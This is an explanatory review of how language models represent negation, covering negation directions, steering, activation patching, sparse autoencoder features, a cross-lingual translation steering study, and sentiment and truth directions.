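# How language models represent negation, and whether "not" directions suppress particular outputs

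## Negation, activation directions and output scores

Negation reverses what a sentence asserts or asks, and English usually expresses it with the word "not". Large language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a single "not" in the prompt should change which token comes next. Researchers are studying the models' internal computations to learn how "not" changes the next token and why it sometimes doesn't.

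The question "What is the capital of Spain?" has one right answer, Madrid, while "What is not the capital of Spain?" has thousands. A correct reply to the second question must avoid Madrid but still name the kind of thing the question is about, such as Paris. "Banana" would be literally true but not a sensible reply. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of about 105,000 such question pairs. Current models repeat their first answer in 37 to 71 percent of the cases they had originally got right. Kassner and Schütze had already argued in 2020 that BERT and its relatives, an earlier generation of models that fill in blanks, had learned too little about negation and largely ignored "not".

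The original prompt is the question without "not", and the negated prompt is the same question with "not". The original answer is Madrid, which the model gives to the original prompt and should not give to the negated one. The two prompts differ in polarity, which is whether a statement is affirmative or negated.

Inserting "not" into a question changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes before answering, in much the same way across very different questions. Yoon and colleagues measured this in Gemma 3-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. At layer 22, the change for each question had a mean cosine similarity of 0.853 with the average change, where 1 would mean that all the changes point in exactly the same direction. An average change like this is called a negation direction. Researchers disagree about how it affects the answer, and most of the direct evidence dates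 from 2026 and comes from open models of up to about 27 billion parameters.

### From prompt to score

Almost all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes them in terms of a residual stream. The model turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers (4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B). Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result to them. The residual stream is this running vector at each token position, and its final value is the sum of the starting vector and every layer's contribution. An activation is any value the model computes along the way.

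Each layer makes two sorts of contribution. Attention heads copy information from earlier token positions to the current one. A head at position i assigns a weight a_ij to each position j up to and including its own, with the weights summing to 1, and then adds

Σ_j a_ij · x_j W_OV

to the residual stream, where x_j is the vector at position j and W_OV is a matrix that training has fixed. The matrix is the same in every prompt but the vectors x_j are not. One and the same head can therefore add a Madrid-related vector in one prompt and a Tokyo-related vector in another, depending on what stands at the positions it copies from.

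MLP neurons are in the other part of the layer, the feed-forward block, and work only on the current position. Each neuron compares the residual stream with a fixed input pattern to produce a single number, its activation. It then multiplies a fixed output vector by that number and adds the result to the residual stream. A neuron whose output vector raises the score for "Paris" can raise it by a lot or a little, or lower it if the activation is negative, but it can't switch to raising the score for "Rome" instead.

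After the last layer the model normalises the final vector, which in most recent models means dividing it by its root mean square and applying a learned gain to each entry. The unembedding matrix W_U then turns the vector into scores. It holds one column, W_U(t), for each token t in the vocabulary, and the dot product of the normalised vector with that column is the token's logit. Softmax converts logits into probabilities:

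p(t) = exp(ℓ_t) / Σ_s exp(ℓ_s)

where ℓ_t is the logit of token t and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

The final vector is a sum, so multiplying each part of it by W_U separately shows how much a given head or neuron adds to the logit of "Madrid". *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) uses this technique, called direct logit attribution, to study how models recall facts. Normalisation complicates this slightly because its divisor depends on the whole vector. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that the map from contributions to logits is linear only if that divisor is held fixed.

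### Finding a direction and testing it

The easiest way to find a negation direction is to subtract. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, took 150 pairs of sentences in each of four languages, such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". They recorded the residual stream at the verb, or at the last token of the sentence, and averaged the differences:

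d = (1/N) Σ_i (h_neg,i − h_orig,i)

Subtraction mostly cancels what the two sentences share (the chapter, the evening), and averaging reduces the effects of "not" that are specific to one sentence. The differences common to the pairs remain, and these may include incidental ones, such as the extra word in an English sentence with "not". So a direction needs testing before anyone calls it a representation of negation.

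Steering is the usual test. During a run the experimenter replaces the activation h with

h' = h + αd

where α sets the strength and the sign. If d points from original to negated prompts, a positive α should add negation and a negative one should remove it. Nguyen and colleagues do this while a model translates a sentence and check whether the translation changes polarity. Yoon and colleagues subtract their direction at the final token of a negated prompt, the position where the model forms its answer, and the original answer returns in up to 48.6 percent of cases. That makes the direction a cause of the changed answer and no mere by-product, though in more than half the cases removing it was not enough to bring the original answer back.

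Activation patching is more targeted. Researchers run the model on both questions about Spain, replace a particular head's output in the negated prompt with its output from the original prompt, and recompute the rest of the network. If the model answers "Madrid" again, that head carried some of the effect of "not". Some researchers instead insert zeros, noise or the head's average output over many prompts. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeros and noise can put a model into states that never arise in ordinary use, and that later components sometimes compensate for the change, which makes an important head look unimportant.

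The logit lens is a way of reading a vector without changing it. It takes a vector from the middle of the network, treats it as the final one, multiplies it by W_U and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. It also works on directions. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) applies it to function vectors, which are extracted from prompts that demonstrate a task by examples. Adding a function vector to a prompt without examples makes the model perform the task. The vector for turning singular nouns into plurals decodes to plural nouns such as "cards", "stocks" and "helmets".

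A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks activations into smaller pieces. It is a separate, smaller network that learns a large stock of directions f_1, f_2 and so on, more of them than the residual stream has dimensions, such that each activation x is roughly a sum of only a few:

x ≈ Σ_i z_i f_i

Most of the coefficients z_i are zero for any given x. The directions are the SAE's features, and some have a recognisable meaning. To look for a negation feature, Nguyen and colleagues rank features by how much more strongly they activate on negated sentences than on the matching affirmative ones, and then steer with the highest-ranking ones. The decomposition is approximate. Ferrando and colleagues cite an estimate that it does not capture 1 to 15 percent of the variance in activations. The missing part may be relevant to negation.

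### What counts as suppression

"Suppressing Madrid" can't be defined as lowering Madrid's logit, because the logit can fall without changing Madrid's probability. Suppose that, in the question about Spain, Madrid has a logit of 8, Paris 5 and Tokyo 4. If these were the only three tokens, softmax would give Madrid 93.6 percent, Paris 4.7 percent and Tokyo 1.7 percent. Lowering every logit by 3, to 5, 2 and 1, divides each exponential by e³ (about 20). This factor cancels between the numerator and the denominator, so the probabilities don't change.

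Ferrando and colleagues express this by noting that logits have no absolute scale. Differences between logits do carry information, because the denominator drops out:

ℓ_a − ℓ_b = ln p(a) − ln p(b)

*Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) gives this identity as the reason for using logit differences. In the example, Madrid's logit is 3 higher than Paris's, so Madrid is about 20 times as probable.

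A negation or model component suppresses a token if it lowers the token's logit relative to those of competing tokens, compared with a matched run without that negation or component. The comparison between tokens and the comparison between runs both matter, and it is easy to omit one.

The choice of competitor matters because the difference between two logits doesn't distinguish lowering one token from raising the other. Lowering Madrid by 3 ties it with Paris at 5, while raising Paris by 3 ties them at 8. The difference is zero in both cases, but comparing Madrid with Tokyo distinguishes them, since Tokyo trails by 1 logit in the first case and by 4 in the second. Even that comparison fails if every other token rises equally. Lowering Madrid by 3 gives the same probabilities as raising every other token in the vocabulary by 3, so finding out which the model did requires looking at its components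 as well as its final output.

The matched run matters because an answer can lose some of its lead over the alternative and still score higher. Zhou and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 648 pairs of short prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". On the negated prompts, the model scored the right answer above the wrong one only 50.5 percent of the time, which looks like guessing. But in 97.4 percent of the pairs, the gap between the two answers had shifted in the right direction compared with the original prompt. So by the definition above, "not" usually put the original answer at a relative disadvantage, even when that answer still scored higher. We can't tell from the two logits alone whether the model lowered one answer or raised the other.

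Yoon and colleagues turn the same comparison into a single score. It measures how far an intervention on the negated prompt moves the gap in log probability between the new answer and the original one back to its value under the original prompt. A score of 0 means the gap did not move, and 1 means it returned completely.

*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) examines a model that places digits in a grid of rows, columns and boxes, and finds attention heads that lower the logit of a digit already present in the region they cover. Replacing one such head's output with its average shows a suppression gap of 1.43 logits on the targets and −0.17 on the controls. This difference suggests that the head suppresses the targets specifically rather than shifting scores in general.

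### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose someone adds a vector d to the residual stream at a middle layer. Later layers only add to the stream, so d is still part of the final sum, where it shifts the logit of each token t by d·W_U(t), up to the scale set by the final normalisation. This shift is the direct effect of d. Every later head and neuron also takes the altered stream as input, so its output may change. The resulting change in the logits is the indirect effect of d.

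Path patching, a refinement of activation patching, can separate a component's direct effect on the logits from its indirect effect through later components. Ferrando and colleagues show that in a one-layer model, an attention head's output enters the formula for the logits twice: it is multiplied directly by W_U, and it is also an input to the feed-forward block, whose output is then multiplied by W_U. Path patching can change either copy without changing the other. Steering and plain activation patching measure both effects together, while the logit lens and direct logit attribution measure only the direct effect. A "not" direction that shows nothing about cities through the logit lens could therefore still affect the logits for cities indirectly.

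In the antonym task, the tokens a vector decodes to can differ greatly from its effect on the model's output. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the function vector of Todd and colleagues for producing opposites decodes to "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong", "negate" and "destroy". These words suggest reversal in general rather than the opposite of any particular word. Yet when the researchers added the vector to a prompt asking what a word means, the share of completions containing the correct antonym rose from 1.5 to 55.2 percent. They also built a substitute vector that matched the original on its top 100 decoded tokens. Used as a function vector, it reached 4.8 percent accuracy, compared with 48.2 percent for the original. A substitute that matched the original across the whole vocabulary reached 39.6 percent, but matching some 50,000 scores leaves little room for a vector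 to differ from the original.

Their most telling result is that function vectors work when added in early and middle layers but have almost no effect when added in the last ones. This suggests that the vectors work by changing what later layers compute, since a vector that acted directly on the output scores should work as well at the end of the network as in the middle.

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, reports a related pattern for mean-difference vectors across twelve tasks and six open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In 10 of the 72 task-model combinations, steering produced the correct answer often enough to count as a success, although the logit lens, applied to the model before steering, had not found that answer at any layer. In 5 of those 10 cases, a small trained network could recover the answer from the same activations, so the information was present in a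 form the logit lens could not decode. Nadaf also finds that the vectors themselves decode to incoherent lists of tokens, even when they steer with over 90 percent accuracy, whereas Todd and colleagues got sensible lists for most of their tasks. The two extract their vectors differently, which may explain the different results. The 10 cases are a minority, and none of the tasks is negation with "not", but they show that an uninformative logit lens reading is poor evidence that a direction does nothing.

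### Why one fixed vector cannot exclude the right answer

The direct effect of a negation direction runs into a difficulty that no choice of numbers can remove. Let d be one vector, the same in every prompt. After adding it, the logit of token t is

(h·W_U(t) + d·W_U(t)) / s

where h is the final vector the prompt would have produced anyway, s is the positive divisor from the final normalisation, and W_U(t) absorbs the learned gains. The first term depends on the prompt. The second doesn't: d adds the same amount to Madrid's score whether the question concerns Spain, Japan or the price of fish. The divisor varies from prompt to prompt, but it is the same for all tokens within one, so it can stretch or shrink the differences between them without ever changing their order.

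In the earlier invented example, the logits for Spain are Madrid 8, Paris 5 and Tokyo 4. For Japan, they are Madrid 4, Paris 5 and Tokyo 8. We assume that the "not" vector lowers only Madrid's logit, by 3, and ignore the divisor.

| Invented example | Madrid | Paris | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, without the vector | 8 (93.6%) | 5 (4.7%) | 4 (1.7%) |
| Spain, with the vector | 5 (42.2%) | 5 (42.2%) | 4 (15.5%) |
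| Japan, without the vector | 4 (1.7%) | 5 (4.7%) | 8 (93.6%) |
| Japan, with the vector | 1 (0.1%) | 5 (4.7%) | 8 (95.2%) |

For Spain, the vector has the intended effect of "not": Madrid loses its lead, and a slightly longer vector would put Paris first. For Japan, the probability of Tokyo, the answer to avoid, rises from 93.6 to 95.2 percent because the vector lowers Madrid's score. A vector that lowered Tokyo's score instead would work for Japan but raise Madrid's probability for Spain. Lowering all three cities' scores equally would leave the probabilities unchanged.

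There is a loophole. A vector that raises Paris by 4 puts Paris at 9 in both prompts, ahead of Madrid in one and of Tokyo in the other. Both answers are correct, and the vector hasn't taken the slightest account of which city each question excludes. It breaks down on "What is not the capital of France?", where it pushes the model harder towards the one wrong answer. The same holds for any fixed vector. Take a set of candidates, each the original answer to some question, and pick the one that d favours most, or one of them if several tie. In the question where that candidate is the original answer, it already has the highest score, and no rival gains more from d than it does. It still wins. However one chooses d, then, there is at least one question it gets wrong by its direct effect. (The loophole is of more than academic interest, since Yoon and colleagues find that real models do lean on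 favourite answers under negation.)

Todd and colleagues make a similar argument about antonyms. If adding a vector v to the representation of "big" gave "small", and adding it to "small" gave "big", then adding it twice would change nothing, so v would have to be zero. Yet their vector does produce antonyms in both directions, because later layers respond to it differently depending on the word.

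Averaging makes the problem worse for negation directions in particular, because it discards any effect "not" had only in the question about Spain, including anything specific to Madrid. Zhou and colleagues reach the same conclusion by looking at language. In "The Colosseum is in the country of", the words "Colosseum" and "country" each contribute to "Italy" independently, and the model can add up their contributions. "Not" can apply to any concept, so it favours no particular answer and contributes nothing useful to the sum.

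Something in the network must therefore combine "not" with what it negates. Attention heads could do this before the answer forms, by bringing "not" together with the negated word so that later heads can pass the result on. It could also happen afterwards, if a general signal reaches the final position and later heads and neurons respond to it according to what else is in the stream. The grid-filling model shows that neither route requires an unusual mechanism. Its heads have fixed weights, but they rule out different digits in different grids because they copy from the digits already on the grid.

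Researchers have proposed several accounts of how models do it for "not":

- Negation is one shared direction, a general marker of polarity that works across sentences and even languages, and the rest of the network turns it into a negated output.
- "Not" reverses other directions that the model already uses, such as those for truth or sentiment.
- Particular components find the excluded word and push its logit down, which is suppression in the strict sense.
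- The model constructs a representation of the negated concept, so that "not gas" promotes "solid".
- Retrieval weakens: less of the information that would have produced Madrid reaches the final position, nothing pushes against Madrid as such, and a favoured alternative takes its place.

Some of these explanations are compatible. A shared direction could signal negation, and later layers could respond to it with suppression, construction or weakened retrieval.

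## The view that negation is one shared direction

If a model represents negation as one general direction, a vector taken from English sentences should also negate French or Chinese ones. This is a demanding test because languages mark negation differently. English puts "not" after an auxiliary verb, French puts "ne" and "pas" around the verb, Vietnamese puts "không" before it, and Chinese uses the character 不 (bù), which may be in the same token as the verb. A vector that represented only the English word, or its place in an English sentence, should have little effect in the other three languages.

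Nguyen and colleagues ran this test on six open models: Gemma 3 1B, 4B and 12B, Qwen3 4B, Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used translation, which these models already do well. Without steering, all six preserved polarity in at least 97 percent of natural sentences when translating from English and at least 93 percent when translating into English. Older systems were less reliable. *It's not a Non-Issue* (2020), which covered 17 translation directions, found that negation could reduce translation quality by more than 60 percent.

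### Matched pairs and a strict definition of success

Nguyen and colleagues extracted the directions from a dataset they call Mini-minus-4. GPT-5.4-mini wrote 350 matched pairs in each of the four languages, on everyday subjects such as food, travel and health. They used 150 pairs to extract the directions, 100 to choose settings and 100 for the final test. No verb occurs in more than one of these groups, so success on the test sentences can't come from what a direction picked up about particular verbs.

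The two sentences in each pair differ as little as the grammar allows. The English sentences all contain a form of "be" or a modal verb such as "will", because turning "She likes it" into "She does not like it" takes more than adding "not". The Chinese pairs use only 不, since the other common negators also convey aspect or mood.

The researchers then computed the mean difference d separately for each layer, token position and language. In English, the verb position worked better than the end of the sentence in all six models, at layers between 8 and 17. The researchers used each model's best layer and position from English for the other languages too. The advantage of the verb position is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding that attention heads copy "not" to the position of the word it negates.

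To steer, they added αd to every token of the source sentence, using α = 2, 4 or 6 to add negation and −2, −4 or −6 to remove it. This is a much larger change than an ordinary "not" would make, because it is several times the average difference and applies to every word of the sentence. They did not add the vector to the instruction or the translation, so it can influence the words of the translation only indirectly, through attention heads that copy from the source sentence.

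A steered translation counts as a flip only if it meets four conditions:

- Its polarity has changed in the intended direction, which a set of rules checks by looking for each language's negation markers.
- It is in the language the prompt asked for, according to an automatic language identifier.
- It is not gibberish: it has between 2 and 200 words, and at least 30 percent of them are distinct.
- Its content is the same. It must score at least 30 out of 100 on chrF, a measure of overlap in short character sequences, against the model's own unsteered translation of the opposite sentence.

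The last condition means that when a model is steered towards negation on "We will finish the chapter tonight", its translation has to be close to the one it would have given for "We will not finish the chapter tonight". The researchers also excluded sentences whose unsteered translation already had the wrong polarity. Human annotators checked 800 of Gemma 3 4B's steered translations and agreed with the automatic classification in 96.5 percent of cases. In 27 of the 28 disagreements, the annotator accepted a flip that the automatic classification had counted as a failure, so the rates below are probably slightly too low.

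### Adding and removing "not"

The table shows the percentage of test sentences that flipped when Nguyen and colleagues added negation (first number) or removed it (second number), using a direction from the same language as the source sentence.

| Source language | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86.9 / 77.0 | 98.0 / 88.0 | 99.0 / 95.0 | 90.9 / 92.7 | 98.0 / 93.0 | 94.9 / 91.0 |
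| Vietnamese | 65.0 / 81.8 | 83.0 / 95.9 | 93.0 / 97.0 | 78.0 / 95.9 | 97.0 / 93.9 | 86.0 / 74.5 |
| French | 82.0 / 99.0 | 92.0 / 94.0 | 84.0 / 100.0 | 60.0 / 98.0 | 95.0 / 98.0 | 87.0 / 95.0 |
| Chinese | 85.0 / 95.5 | 99.0 / 97.9 | 98.0 / 96.9 | 97.0 / 95.7 | 99.0 / 94.5 | 95.0 / 95.8 |

Of the 48 rates, 43 reach 80 percent. Three of the five that fall short involve Vietnamese, among them Llama's 74.5 percent for removal.

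To test whether any vector of the same length would have the same effect, the researchers repeated the experiment with random vectors, five for each setting. The typical rate for adding negation was 0 percent in every model and language. For removing it, the typical rate was usually close to 0 and never above 8 percent (Gemma 3 1B on Chinese). This difference makes sense because almost any disturbance might make a model omit the negation expressed by "không", but only a very particular one would make it insert a negation that the source sentence lacks. The original vectors' success at adding negation is therefore more impressive than their success at removing it.

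The removal rates leave a gap. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) deals with a different behaviour, models' refusal of requests, but sets out two properties that one would expect of any direction that reliably controls a behaviour. Adding the direction should bring the behaviour about, and projecting it out of the activations should suppress it. Projecting out means

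h' = h − (h·u)u

where u is the direction scaled to length 1. This deletes exactly as much of the direction as the activation contains. Nguyen and colleagues instead subtract a fixed multiple, which can carry the activation past neutral, to a point more affirmative than any ordinary sentence would reach. Their results show that such a push makes the model translate a negated sentence as an affirmative one. But the model may not need this direction to recognise negation in the first place, because other directions could hold the same information.

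Subtracting the direction did more than delete the word "not". In the evaluation set, the six models between them translated 44 negated Chinese sentences into English without an explicit marker, using words like "unwilling", "dissatisfied" and "rarely". The flip rates exclude these translations because the scoring rules look for markers, so they were examined by hand. Subtracting the direction reversed the meaning of 30 of the 44, or 68.2 percent. Qwen3 4B's "We are unwilling to participate in the discussion" became "We want to participate in the discussion", and colleagues who "rarely order takeout" were now described as ordering it often. The meaning reversed in 19 of 22 cases for the Gemma and Llama models and in 11 of 22 for the two Qwen models.

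These cases rule out the idea that the direction is just a switch for the output token "not". They provide less evidence about words such as "unwilling", because the Chinese sentences all contain 不 (the Chinese for "unwilling" is literally "not willing") and the steering acts on the Chinese. Nguyen and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether the same direction is active when a source sentence contains "unwilling" or "fail".

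### From one language to another

The main evidence that languages share a negation direction comes from applying one language's direction to sentences in another, with the layer, position and strength unchanged. Across the six models and four languages, the English direction added negation in 48 to 100 percent of cases and removed it in 77 to 99 percent. In Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.5 9B, it worked almost as well on the other three languages as on English, adding negation in 93 to 100 percent of cases and removing it in 88 to 99 percent. Averaged over all language pairs, the models' transfer rates were roughly 80 to 95 percent for both operations.

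Adding negation to Vietnamese sentences is the hardest case for transfer, and the French direction succeeds only 45 to 81 percent of the time, depending on the model. In Llama, the French direction also often fails to remove negation, succeeding 43 percent of the time on English, 49 percent on Chinese and 61 percent on Vietnamese.

The researchers repeated the comparison layer by layer to check whether the languages' representations of negation coincided only at the chosen layer. Flip rates for a language's own direction and for the other languages' directions rose and fell together. If the models first built a separate negation for each language and merged them later, one would expect some layers where only the language's own direction works.

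The researchers also trained linear classifiers to tell negated from affirmative sentences, and these reached perfect accuracy in the middle layers. A classifier trained on one language usually worked on the others. But classification succeeded over a much wider range of layers than steering did, so detecting polarity in a layer doesn't guarantee that changing it there will change the output.

The direction also hardly depends on the target language. The instruction names that language before the source sentence begins, so it could have affected how the models represent the sentence. Yet the English directions extracted under instructions to translate into Vietnamese, French and Chinese had cosine similarities of at least 0.9896 with one another. Nearly the same vector therefore leads to "không", "ne … pas" or "不", depending on the instruction. This fits a general marker of polarity much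 better than a vector that raises or lowers the probability of particular output words.

Directions from different source languages are less alike. Their cosine similarities range from 0.48 to 0.82 and average about 0.65 in each model, whereas the random vectors had cosines of at most 0.06 with the negation directions. At a cosine of 0.65, projecting one direction onto the other keeps about 42 percent of its squared length (0.65² ≈ 0.42). "One shared direction" is thus a simplification. The directions have a large common part, which presumably explains the transfer, but each also has a large part specific to its source language.

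Two of the Gemma models at first looked far more uniform. The average cosine was 0.960 in Gemma 3 4B and 0.965 in Gemma 3 12B, but one of the few thousand numbers in each vector accounted for 84 to 93 percent of the vector's squared length. Setting that number to zero lowered the averages to 0.643 and 0.673. It changed the flip rates from steering by only about half a percentage point on average, so the number had little to do with negation. The 0.853 alignment that Yoon and colleagues report for Gemma 3 12B, at another layer and position, needs the same check.

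Nguyen and colleagues then tested the English directions from three models (Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3.5 9B and Llama) on Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, languages they had not used to extract or tune the directions. The lowest rates were 85.6 percent for addition and 88.0 percent for removal, both in Llama.

They also built a second dataset, FLORES-minus-4, from 216 sentences of a standard translation benchmark. These sentences are longer and more natural, such as "Schneider testified via videolink from a USAF base in his homeland". The researchers steered only the tokens of the main clause, and a language model judged the results. In Gemma and Qwen, the English direction added negation in at least 84.2 percent of cases and removed it in at least 97.6 percent. In Llama, it added negation to only 58.4 percent of the Vietnamese sentences, 62.6 percent of the Chinese and 66.7 percent of the French,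 and removed it from only 65.0 percent of the Vietnamese. These rates may be a little too high. Out of 1,728 translations, human annotators rejected 106 flips that the automatic judge had accepted and accepted only 3 that it had rejected.

A model with a shared representation can still be more competent in some languages than in others. In *Negation*, Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues (2025) tested models in several languages on inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Both accuracy and robustness to negation depended on the language.

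### Single features that control polarity

A mean difference can mix several things together, so Nguyen and colleagues looked for individual SAE features that control polarity in the three models just mentioned, which have public autoencoders. They ranked the features on the English pairs, steered with the top ten together to find layers where this had any effect, and then tested the features in those layers one at a time. For a fair comparison, they scaled each feature's vector to the same length as the vector used to steer along the mean difference.

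Most of the features tested did little, but each model had at least one that flipped polarity in over 80 percent of English sentences. The best feature in Gemma 3 4B reached at least 91 percent for both addition and removal in all four languages, and the best in Qwen3.5 9B reached at least 93 percent. Llama's best feature stayed above 82 percent in English, French and Chinese, but in Vietnamese it fell to 72.0 percent for addition and 57.1 percent for removal.

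One feature would not necessarily have worked across so many languages. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026), an earlier study with three of the same authors, looked for features involved in translation generally in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B. In each model, 22 features appeared in all four settings searched, but only one of them improved translation in the large majority of 23 language configurations.

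The three polarity features activate on different tokens:

- Gemma's, at layer 4, detects negation markers. In the 150 negated English sentences used for extraction it fired 132 times on "not" and 18 times on "cannot", and in the Vietnamese and French sentences it fired 150 times each on "không" and "pas". It makes some odd mistakes. In affirmative Chinese sentences it fired 41 times on 很 ("very"), which stands where 不 would otherwise be.
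- Llama's, at layer 13, fires mostly on other words in a negated sentence. It fired on the full stop 83 times in the negated English sentences and never in the affirmative ones. It fires less often on Vietnamese, which may be why it controls Vietnamese so poorly.
- Qwen's, at layer 10, does both, with 132 activations on "not" and 107 on the full stop.

Each of these three features comes from a different model, so their order by layer doesn't show that a model first detects the negation marker and then passes that information to the rest of the sentence. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features, also lists one at layer 31 of Gemma 3 12B that fires mainly on "not" and "n't", according to an automatically written description, so marker detection isn't confined to early layers.

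Gemma's layer-4 feature activates where the input contains a negation marker. When a sentence has no such marker, steering with the feature's vector makes the model translate the sentence as if it had one.

Neuronpedia also lists the tokens that a feature directly raises and lowers, as with the logit lens. For a negation feature at layer 12 of Gemma 2B, an older and smaller model, the highest-scoring tokens are "not" in various capitalisations, followed by "necessarily". The lowest-scoring tokens include "Languedoc", "Île" and "Pyrene". These relate to French geography and are not the words English speakers most often negate, so the feature's direct effect probably isn't to suppress whatever "not" applies to. The list doesn't cover indirect effects.

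### Weak sharing in an earlier study

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) had already looked for shared SAE features in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, a model built for 23 languages. For each grammatical concept and language, they trained a classifier to recognise the concept from middle-layer activations. They then estimated which 32 features most influenced the classifier and compared the lists across languages. For some concepts, the overlap between lists reached 50 percent, measured as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features in the lists combined.

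The results for negation were weaker. Nguyen and colleagues describe the cross-lingual sharing in these results as weak. Brinkmann and colleagues mention negative polarity only as an exception to the general agreement between their two models.

The two studies measure different things, so they are easier to reconcile than they seem. If two languages share one negation feature and each has 31 of its own, the overlap is only 1/63, less than 2 percent, but steering with the shared feature might still work in both languages. A low overlap would mean that much of what the model represents about negation is specific to a language, which the cosines of around 0.65 also suggest.

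Brinkmann and colleagues also noticed that some features with a strong effect on the classifier lacked a similar effect on the text the model generated. They steered translations with single features only for tense, gender and number, so they have no steering result for negation to compare with the flip rates. The choice of model may matter too. Nguyen and colleagues found the weakest transfer in Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of one of the two models Brinkmann and colleagues used.

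### Controlling polarity is not suppressing content

The translation study provides strong evidence that these models have a general marker of polarity. It provides only limited evidence about suppression, because the fourth condition for a flip is that the content must stay the same. When the researchers add negation to "We will finish the chapter tonight", the translation must still contain the words for "finish", "chapter" and "tonight". The negation marker outscores the verb at one position, and then the verb follows. A translation that avoided the verb would probably count against the direction. In the question about Spain, by contrast, a reply fails if it names Madrid.

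This also explains why a fixed vector can do so well here, even though no fixed vector can exclude the right answer to every question by its direct effect. Reversing the polarity of a translation requires the same change in every sentence, while the answer to exclude differs from question to question.

The benchmark of Yoon and colleagues includes four of the six models. Gemma 3 12B's own negation directions flip 84 to 100 percent of translations. Yet when Yoon and colleagues inserted a negation such as "not" into questions that this model had answered correctly, it changed its answer in only 47.4 percent of cases on average. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 28.9 percent. A model can therefore have a working polarity marker that researchers can control and still give the answer it should exclude.

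A defender of the shared direction can reply that the marker was meant only as a signal, and that the failures happen later, where the rest of the network should act on it. The translation study can't settle this, because Nguyen and colleagues scored finished translations and did not track the logits of the words in them. It is therefore unknown whether their directions lower the logits of any content words.

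## The view that negation reverses other directions, such as truth and sentiment

A polarity marker indicates that a sentence contains a negation, but "not" also changes what the words around it convey. For example, adding "never" to "fail", which is usually bad news, makes it good news. On the second account, negation acts on features the model already has, moving a word or sentence from one end of a scale towards the other, such as from bad to good or from false to true. Most of the evidence is from 2023 and 2024 and comes from models that are now old, though researchers retested parts of it in 2025 and 2026.

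### Sentiment

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a sentiment direction in the 12-layer GPT-2 Small. They put 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives into a short film review and recorded the residual stream at the adjective. An algorithm split these activations into two clusters without using the positive and negative labels. They used the vector from one cluster's centre to the other's as the sentiment direction. Four other methods, including the mean difference, gave similar directions. In the first layer, the five directions had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 with one another and at most 0.024 with a random direction.

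Projecting the residual stream at a word onto this direction gives the word a sentiment value at each layer. In "You never fail. Don't doubt it. I don't like you", the values for "fail" and "doubt" are negative in the first layers and positive a few layers later, while the value for "like" goes from positive to negative. Across 27 such examples, the negated word's value changed sign between layers 1 and 10 in 96 percent of cases, compared with 78 to 100 percent for the other methods. For four of the five methods, the median flip was less than 100 percent of the word's initial value, so the reversal was often partial.

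This experiment compares two layers of the same run, not a negated prompt with a matched original prompt, so a value could have drifted for reasons unrelated to negation. A general drift is unlikely, however, because "fail" and "like" moved in opposite directions.

The researchers also tested whether the direction affects the output by swapping only the sentiment component of the activations between positive and negative reviews in Pythia-1.4B, another open model. Swapping along a direction optimised for this purpose reversed the model's preference between positive and negative completions in all of the artificial reviews and in 53.5 percent of 460 pairs of phrases from real ones. The direction from clustering reversed it in 72.7 and 14.8 percent of cases respectively, and a random direction reversed it in almost none. The published version of the study, *Language Models Linearly Represent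 Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2024), also tests replacing the sentiment component with its average, a form of ablation. Doing this at every token and layer of Pythia-2.8B reduced accuracy from 100 to 62 percent on single sentences and to 57 percent on longer reviews, where guessing would give 50 percent.

So the models use the direction when they produce words about sentiment. But none of these interventions tests whether undoing the flip at a negated word changes the output. The evidence for the flip and for the direction's effect on the output comes from separate experiments, mostly on different models.

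Tigges and colleagues left open which components cause the flip, but gave some examples from GPT-2 Small that they call anecdotal. A neuron in layer 3 activates on "hesitate" when a negation comes before it. Its output vector is among those most strongly aligned with the sentiment axis. An attention head in layer 1 contributes to this activation by attending from "hesitate" to the preceding word if that word is "not", but not if it is "always". Another neuron, in layer 5, activates on negative words after contractions such as "didn't". These examples suggest that a head brings information about "not" to the word it negates, and a neuron responds to the combination by pushing the representation along the sentiment axis.

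Sentiment also spreads from the words that express it to nearby punctuation. Ablating the sentiment direction only at commas reduced Pythia-2.8B's accuracy to 82 percent, a drop almost half as large as the full effect. Researchers looking for truth directions similarly take their measurements at the full stop.

### Why truth directions can fail on negated statements

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave the LLaMA-2 models simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". In the two larger models, true and false statements on the same topic formed clearly separate groups. A direction from the false group to the true group is called a truth direction. Levinstein and Herrmann had already shown that an earlier truth classifier, trained on affirmative statements, failed on negated ones.

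Marks and Tegmark found that in the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true for negated statements about cities is opposite to the one for affirmative statements. The two directions are at right angles around layer 12 and point the same way in later layers.

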